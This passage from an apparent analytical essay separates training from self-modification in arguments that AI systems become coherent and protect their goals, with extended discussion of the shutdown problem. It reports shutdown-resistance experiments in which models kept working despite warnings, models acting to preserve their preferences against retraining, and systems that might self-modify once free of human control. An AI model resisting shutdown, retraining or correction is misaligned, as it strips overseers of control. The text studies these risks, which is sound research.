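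Memory would help an agent make that choice. An agent that starts every session from saved code and notes can't easily learn that its earlier selves planned a careful redesign each evening and made quick fixes each morning. A log of plans and actions would reveal the pattern, if the agent could tell a change of mind from a sensible response to new information. The agent could then go from naive to sophisticated without gaining any ability to bind itself.

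The agent would also need enough autonomy to decide for itself which changes stay. A self-improving coding system would have to let the agent edit the rules that select its successors, which *Darwin Godel Machine* leaves for future work. In an AI company, this autonomy could grow gradually. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Anthropic believes that people still control the direction of its work, but human code review has already become a bottleneck. If review takes a tenth of a project's original time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project can go at most ten times faster. That gives a company a reason to let models approve more changes themselves. A model that approved changes by the company's tests would still be applying an outside standard, so its consistency would shift from imposed to chosen only if it began to substitute its own standard.

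Time-consistent behavior that begins as an agent's choice can also be passed on through training. Suppose an agent learned from its log that it tended to abandon long tasks, and wrote a rule that fixed the problem. If its developers then trained the next model on records of that agent's successful work, the next model would keep its plans without having predicted that it might abandon them or decided on a rule to prevent it.

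Researchers could test whether coding agents choose to be consistent over time by adapting a test for sophisticated discounting, which checks whether people will give something up to commit to a plan. They could let an agent give up part of its computing budget to lock in a rule for all its later sessions, then compare agents whose logs show broken plans with agents whose logs don't. Only the agents with broken plans would have a reason to give up computing for the rule.

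## How risk arguments go wrong when the two are merged

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, outlines a common reason to expect capable AI systems to be coherent, though he doubts it. The argument is that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is open to sure losses, and that optimization will penalize these losses until they disappear. He also describes the expectation, which Omohundro shares, that capable agents will protect their goals from change.

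Together, these ideas form a short argument:

1. Agents with inconsistent preferences lose things they value.
2. Optimization removes losses of this kind.
3. Advanced AI systems will therefore be coherent.
4. They will therefore hold stable long-run goals and protect them.

According to Tarsney, people who use the argument to predict a catastrophe also assume that developers can't be confident before release that they have trained dangerous tendencies out of a system, and that a power-seeking system with superhuman abilities would endanger humanity. He isn't sure how much weight the whole case deserves, because it is unclear how hard these tendencies will be to remove.

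"Optimization" in this argument can mean either training or an agent's efforts to improve itself. Arbital's entry on coherence treats both as parts of one path from incoherent systems to coherent ones. But training better supports the claim that optimization removes losses, while self-modification better supports the claim that systems will protect their goals.

### When training does the optimizing

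Training corrects only losses that affect the training score, and only in situations that occur during training. Any improvement in how a learner responds to a trader it has never met must carry over from other choices.

Researchers disagree about how much carries over. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) discusses a model by the AI researchers Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who assume that training constrains an agent only in the situations it visits. Their agent learns a reward function, a rule that assigns a reward to each situation, and is equally likely to learn any function that would produce the best behavior during training.

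The agent then meets a new situation, in which it can shut itself down or continue. For any reward function that makes shutting down the best choice, swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward for some state the agent can keep returning to gives another, equally likely function. If the agent discounts the future only slightly, continuing is better than shutting down under this second function. Each additional state of this kind adds another such function, so the estimated chance that the agent shuts down can become very small.

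Thorstad, a philosopher, rejects the assumption that all these functions are equally likely. Modern systems learn general features of situations, so one that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one. He accepts that behavior in new situations is imperfect, and that current training may include too little experience with shutdown requests.

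Neither view supports the whole risk argument. Krakovna and Kramar's agent is coherent in new situations only because they assume it maximizes a single reward function everywhere, with constant discounting. If Thorstad is right, training makes an agent's behavior consistent in situations similar to those it was trained on, and a chance to protect its goals may not be similar to any of them.

Suppose a trained learner waits for the 30, and someone is about to edit it to take the 16 instead. The learner can pay 1 to block the edit. If no edits occur in training, the gradient on blocking is zero. If edits do occur and the trainer counts all the money, blocking earns 29 and allowing the edit earns 16, so training teaches the learner to block edits. But if the trainer adds 14 whenever the learner allows an edit, allowing it earns 30, and training teaches the learner to accept edits. In all three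 cases the trainer uses a fixed score for the whole run, so each can produce a time-consistent system. Whether that system protects its goals depends on which situations and payments the score covers.

Thorstad describes an experiment that fits this account. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, kept answering problems in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

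Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to shut down. It also disappeared when they explained that the shutdown was to replace the models with a more capable system. An agent protecting its goals would have had more reason to resist after hearing this. The resistance therefore looks more like a learned habit of finishing assigned work, though Thorstad warns against drawing broad conclusions from one task.

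### When the agent does the optimizing

An agent that corrects itself by its own standard has a reason to protect that standard. Omohundro's reasoning then supports the last step of the risk argument, because an agent that judges every change by its present goals will usually reject changes to those goals.

The proof by Everitt and colleagues covers only agents that judge the future by their present goals and predict the effects of changing themselves. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists a third condition, that the agent's reward function must not favor such changes.

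Some standard learning methods produce agents that don't meet these conditions. Model-free agents learn which actions lead to reward without a model that predicts what will happen, so they don't judge future scenarios by their current goals. Q-learning, a common method, estimates the value of an action as if the agent will choose the best actions afterward. An agent trained this way could learn to wait for the 30 every time and still be indifferent to an edit that would make it take the 16, because it would still estimate value as if it will choose well.

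The claim that optimization removes losses is much weaker if the agent has to do the optimizing by modifying itself. The agent needs enough self-knowledge to find the flaw, access to whatever causes it, and a motive to fix it. AI Impacts concludes that there is generally an incentive for coherence but that, for all anyone knows, it may often be too weak to matter.

The merged risk argument is invalid because it uses "coherent" in two senses. It claims that training makes a system coherent by removing behavior that leads to losses, and that a coherent system will protect its goals when it can modify itself. In the first claim, "coherent" means that the system's behavior fits the trainer's score. The second claim also requires the system to have preferences of its own, judge the future by them and foresee what a change would do. A policy that consists of a table with the entry "Tuesday: wait"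 is time-consistent, but it cannot protect goals because it has none of these abilities.

| | Training | Self-modification |
|---|---|---|
| Standard applied | The trainer's score | The agent's preferences when it makes the change |
| Timing | After a mistake has lowered the score | Possibly before any loss, once the agent foresees it |
| Range of situations | Those in training and others the system treats alike | Any that the agent can foresee |
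| What changes | Behavior, and perhaps the preferences behind it | The agent's preferences, or the options left to its later self |
| What would stop it | A score that omits the loss, a better action that the learner never tries, or the end of training | Lack of self-knowledge, access or motive |

### Consistent agents that want different things

Merging the two processes also hides which goals a coherent system would have. Suppose the choice is between 16 on Tuesday and 23 on Wednesday. A trainer who doesn't discount selects an agent that waits, since 23 is more than 16. A hyperbolic agent that permanently fixed its weights on Monday takes the 16, because by those weights the 16 is worth 8 and the 23 is worth 7.67. One that fixed them on Tuesday also takes the 16, but would do so for any Wednesday payment below 32.

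| Payment on Wednesday | Trained without discounting | Fixed its weights on Monday | Fixed its weights on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | Waits | Takes the 16 | Takes the 16 |
| 30 | Waits | Waits | Takes the 16 |
| 40 | Waits | Waits | Waits |

All three agents are time-consistent. A tester who offered only 40 would see no difference between them. Someone who argues that a coherent agent must wait for the 23, because taking the 16 wastes 7, applies the trainer's standard to agents that don't share it.

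The difference can be much larger over longer delays. Suppose that thirty days after the Monday rewrite, each agent must choose between 16 that day and a larger sum 100 days later. The trained agent waits for 17. The agent with Monday's weights waits only if the later sum is above about 67.60. An exponential discounter with δ = 0.5 is just as time-consistent, but it wouldn't wait for less than about 2 × 10^31.

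Time-consistency doesn't imply long-run goals. An exponential discounter can keep every plan it makes while giving a reward ten days away less than a thousandth of the weight of one today. A system with stable long-run goals must get its concern for the distant future from somewhere else, such as a training score that covers long periods or the weight the agent gave to future rewards when it rewrote itself. Someone who predicts long-run goals from coherence alone has left out that other source.

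### False reassurance

Treating the two processes as one can also make AI systems seem safer than they are. Today's models often contradict themselves when researchers vary the outcomes or the wording of a question. These contradictions show how much inconsistency training has left in place, but they don't show whether a later system could remove the rest itself. Someone who misses this distinction might conclude from training's uneven progress that a dangerous system with stable goals is far off.

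If a hyperbolic agent locked in the weights it now gives to future dates, most of its impatience would disappear within a month, without any further training. A tester who extrapolated a gradual trend from training might not predict this change. A developer might also rely on the impatience as a safeguard, because such an agent seems unlikely to sacrifice much now for a distant goal.

Miller and Yampolskiy argue that if an AGI's utility function emerges unpredictably from its code, the AGI will almost certainly start out time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting cause inconsistency. A utility function copied from human preferences could inherit people's inconsistency. An inconsistent system might later have a reason to make itself consistent, and might wait to do so until people no longer controlled it.

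They advise programmers to choose a time-consistent utility function from the start, which would make the system's behavior easier to predict and remove this particular motive for self-modification. But if the programmers chose the wrong goals, the agent would have stable preferences for them, so following the advice makes it more important to choose the right goals.

Preventing self-modification can also give false reassurance. A system that can't edit its code, weights or instructions can't rewrite its own discount function, but further training can still change how it behaves. The two-action learner never had access to its own logit, and training still taught it to wait. A developer who relied on a system's time inconsistency for safety could lose that protection in the next round of training.

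Freezing a system's weights doesn't prevent it from binding its later self through notes or outside contracts. Everitt and colleagues expect that it will be hard to stop highly intelligent agents from modifying themselves, and think it would be more robust to build agents that don't want to. Restricting an agent's access doesn't remove any motive it has to modify itself, and neither restricting access nor removing the motive changes what the training algorithm does.

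### The dispute over shutdown

Researchers disagree about whether incomplete preferences would help them build AI systems that people can reliably turn off. Thornley, who questioned the coherence theorems, describes the shutdown problem as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently.

Thorstad explains why Thornley thinks this is difficult. Under the theorem's six conditions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses it. If the agent prefers what it expects after the button is pressed, it will try to get the button pressed. One condition is that the agent reasons backward from its own predicted later choices, so the theorem applies to agents with foresight.

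An agent with complete preferences would be neutral only if it valued both prospects exactly equally, so a slightly better reward for staying on would end its neutrality. An agent with incomplete preferences can stay neutral despite such a change, just as a person may have no preference between a holiday by the sea and one in the mountains, even when the seaside holiday includes free breakfast.

Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length. Such an agent would rather earn 10 than 5 over a five-hour life, but would have no preference between earning 10 in five hours and 2 in one hour. Developers train the agent by rewarding it less when it keeps choosing the same length and preventing it from remembering its earlier choices. The agent then does best by choosing between lengths at random.

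Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested this method in 2026 on agents that collect coins on a grid and can press a button that changes the length of the game. They measured neutrality by how evenly an agent spread its choices over the possible lengths. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores about 0.47. They measured usefulness by comparing the coins an agent collected with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

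Thorstad objects that the method makes agents much less effective. Suppose an agent can collect at most 1 coin in a short game and 10 in a long one, and pressing a button makes the game long. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects 10. A perfectly neutral agent presses it half the time and collects 5.5 on average. Both get the maximum usefulness score because each collects all the coins available in the game it plays. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the ordinary idea of usefulness.

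Thornley's proposal and these results concern training. The reward produces a gap in the agent's preferences, much as Barrington's rewards would produce absolute constraints. The agents on the grid cannot rewrite themselves, so their success doesn't show that a more capable agent would keep the gap.

The AI researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with incomplete preferences can do better, by its own original preferences, if it completes them through a contract, a precommitment or self-modification. Wentworth had argued four years earlier that such preferences need not cause any loss.

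In their example, John and David share a pizza, and each can veto a change of topping. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom if no one offers them a direct swap to pepperoni.

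Before any offers arrive, they can sign a contract in which each sometimes gives up his veto. Suppose they choose the probabilities so that the contract turns mushroom into anchovy in 10% of cases and anchovy into pepperoni in another 10%. They then get anchovy as often as before, mushroom 10 percentage points less often, and pepperoni 10 points more often, so both are better off on average.

If Thornley's agent did the same, it could lose the property that made it safe. If mushroom stands for earning 5 in a five-hour life, pepperoni for earning 10 in a five-hour life, and anchovy for earning 2 in a one-hour life, a completed ranking would put pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. The agent would then have a reason to avoid an early shutdown whenever it expected to earn 10.

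The main claim is about self-modification, since the agent changes itself because it foresees a loss by its own standard. But Wentworth and Lorell notice that John and David ignore future offers while trading and consider them only when signing the contract. They suggest this could be realistic if the preferences are optimized beforehand by a designer, by evolution, or by stochastic gradient descent, the standard algorithm for training neural networks.

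The argument here switches from the agent's own choices to an outside process, which need not push the agent toward complete preferences. Thornley's trainer penalizes agents that keep choosing the same trajectory length, so training would work against a complete ranking of different lengths. A designer who wanted an agent that allows shutdown would also have no reason to complete that ranking. Gradient descent changes the agent based on its score, regardless of whether the agent's own preferences would recommend the change.

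Wentworth and Lorell's other solution is to let John and David consider future offers while trading. The argument is then still about self-modification, but it requires more of the agent. The value of holding a mushroom pizza might change as trading time runs out, so the contract would have to be a policy that adapts. John and David might also fail to agree on a contract because they expect different offers. Wentworth and Lorell describe the argument as an intuitive presentation that someone else should make rigorous.

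Petersen replies in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* with a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. Among the plans it currently finds acceptable, the agent may choose any that was not strictly worse than another of them at an earlier point. Suppose John and David hold a mushroom pizza and know that they can swap it for anchovy, and then the anchovy for pepperoni. Under the rule, they can't plan to end with mushroom, because they prefer pepperoni. They accept the anchovy and may then either keep it or take the pepperoni. They avoid the loss that the contract was supposed to prevent without completing their preferences.

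Petersen proves that an agent that follows the rule and knows its future options never ends up with something worse, by its own preferences, than another available plan would have given it. The same holds in many cases when the agent is uncertain. The proof is therefore an argument against a motive for self-modification, because the agent has no foreseeable loss of this kind to correct. The proof doesn't show that training would produce an agent that follows the rule, and nobody has tested whether Cullen's agents do.

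The rule might still make an agent behave as if its preferences were complete. Petersen answers this concern with the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it starts walking toward the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but both destinations were acceptable when it set out. Petersen also considers agents that don't know all their future options. If no new options appear, the rule never completes the agent's preferences. If new ones do appear, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how far the rule can complete them.

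The pizza example, however, shows a weakness when applied to shutdown. John and David always give up the mushroom, although they have no preference between mushroom and anchovy. Likewise, an agent due to earn 5 in a five-hour life would always exchange it for a one-hour life if it could later exchange that for a five-hour life earning 10. It might then keep the one-hour life or make the second exchange, since Petersen's rule allows both. Either way, it has reliably taken a step that changes how long it may run. This may be acceptable in an agent that must never resist shutdown, but not in one that must never influence when it shuts down.

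### Training that hands over to the agent

The strongest defense of the merged argument treats the two processes as successive stages. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, published online to accompany Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that current systems can't rewrite themselves as they wish, because they understand their own weights no better than people understand their own neurons. But a more intelligent system might learn to edit its weights, or a system produced by gradient descent might design a successor that is easier to understand.

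On this view, training only needs to produce a system capable enough to remove the remaining losses itself and protect its goals without being taught to. This repairs the argument by adding the premise that training will produce an agent that understands itself, can change itself and wants to become more coherent.

Some of this is plausible. A system that plans a project lasting weeks has to predict what it will do later, and bad predictions may make the project fail and lower the system's score. Training on long tasks could therefore give a system knowledge of its own later choices. Access could also grow as companies let AI systems write more of the code that trains and runs their successors.

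The motive is harder to establish, partly because successful training reduces it. If training has already taught an agent to wait for the 30, the agent gains nothing on that choice by rewriting its discount function. The handover matters most for inconsistencies that training missed, which the agent must find in situations where it has had little practice. It is also hard to verify that an agent wants to change by asking it. If Anyone Builds It reports that in the summer of 2025, when asked how it would like to be different, ChatGPT mentioned a better memory of earlier conversations. The page treats this answer as uninformative because language models also claim to be hungry.

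If the handover does happen, its timing can affect which preferences the agent keeps, even when the training and the repair are the same. Suppose training gradually reduces the steepness κ in the agent's discount formula, 1/(1+κt), from 1 toward 0, and on some Monday the agent permanently fixes its current weights. If κ is still 1, the agent will take 16 on Tuesday over 23 on Wednesday. If κ has fallen to 0.5, the 16 is worth 10.67 and the 23 is worth 11.50, so the agent will wait. The agent's choice changes at a κ of about 0.78.

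If Anyone Builds It argues similarly about goals in general, saying that an AI that fixes its own flaws will decide for itself what counts as a flaw. Even if developers had instilled some humane goals, the system might, on reflection, prefer others. A system with something like curiosity, for example, might replace it with a more efficient calculation of what information is worth. The people who expect a handover therefore expect the standard to change with it, and they think this makes the situation more dangerous.

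After the handover, the two processes can work against each other. A trainer who wants the agent to wait for 17 on Wednesday would keep adjusting it, and the agent would count the adjustment as a loss by its fixed weights. Researchers have found that some language models may act to keep their current preferences when they expect retraining. An agent that did this consistently could limit what training changed, but training could still alter preferences that the agent failed to defend.

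Yudkowsky anticipates part of this problem on Arbital, where he writes that developers who needed an incoherent agent for safety would have to contend with both the pressures that produce the agent and the pressures it applies to itself or to other agents it builds. Petersen's rule, applied to Thornley's proposal, addresses only the agent's own motive to change. Suppose developers later train the neutral agent to collect as many coins as possible in the games where it can reach 1 or 10. If p is the probability that the agent presses the button, the gradient on pressing is 9p(1 − p), or 2.25 at p = 0.5. Further training would make the agent press the button more often, even if it had no wish to complete its preferences and no way to edit itself.
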